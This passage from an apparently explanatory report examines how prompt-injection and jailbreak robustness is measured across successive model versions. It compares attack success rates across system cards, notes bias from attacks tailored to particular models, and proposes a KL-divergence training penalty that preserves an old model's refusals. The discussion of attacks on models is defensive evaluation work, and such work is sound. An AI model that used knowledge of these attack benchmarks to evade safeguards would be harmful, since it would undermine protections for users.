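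Comparing figures from different system cards is risky because the tests change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on one injection benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The later card for Fable 5.1 lists 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on an enlarged version of that benchmark, with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. Taking the old model's figure from one card and the new model's from the other could make a harder test look like a regression, or hide part of a real improvement.

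The origin of the attacks can also bias a comparison. The benchmark's attacks come from public competitions against particular models. Those models usually do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. Similarly, a new version will probably look more robust than it is if a developer only replays attacks that worked on the old version, as with stored adversarial images.

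OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests that replay jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, followed by new rounds of automated attacks. It calls the model significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injection, but gives no attack success rates. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 also gave only relative improvements, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores for prompt injection but did not show how attack success changes over repeated attempts.

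Outside testing does not always show steady improvement either: Franco found Fable 5.1 the least resistant of three Claude models, although the attacking model had changed between rounds. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.)

Developers who run the same prompts on both versions already have most of the data needed to count security flips. They could publish a two-by-two table like the one for C3 and C5, and the number of apparent flips between two runs of the old version.

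### Training a new version to keep refusing

The old-model term in RCAT has a natural counterpart for language models. Let $r$ be the old model's refusal of a harmful prompt $x$, and let $T$ be its length in tokens (words or parts of words). A developer could add this penalty to the training loss:

$$\beta\sum_{x\,:\,\text{old model refuses}}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t}),\ p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})\big).$$

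Here $p(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})$ is a model's probability distribution over the next token, given the prompt and the refusal so far. As in RCAT, the penalty applies only where the old model behaves well. To match RCAT fully, the developer would also have to generate new attacks against the new model throughout training. For prompt injection, $r$ would be the old model's continuation of the user's real task.

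Averaging over tokens creates a problem that classifiers don't have. Suppose the old model begins its refusal with 99% probability and the new one with only 10%, but both continue in the same way after the first token. That token contributes a divergence of about 2.2 and the rest contribute nothing, so the average over a 100-token refusal is only 0.022, even though the new model begins some other reply 90% of the time. Giving the first few tokens more weight would reduce this problem.

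The evidence is also mixed on how well KL divergence tracks what a model forgets. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found it a strong and consistent predictor of forgetting after fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found its predictive value limited and inconsistent. Both groups looked at average forgetting, not at individual prompts.

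*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses self-distillation for safety training, in which a model learns from its own outputs rather than those of a separate teacher. The paper's "flip rates" of 9% to 77.5% compare safety prompts on the same base model, not successive versions. For the smallest model tested, the safety score after training was 0.844 with the prompt that had the highest flip rate and 0.642 with the prompt that had the lowest. Both scores are averages, not counts of security flips.
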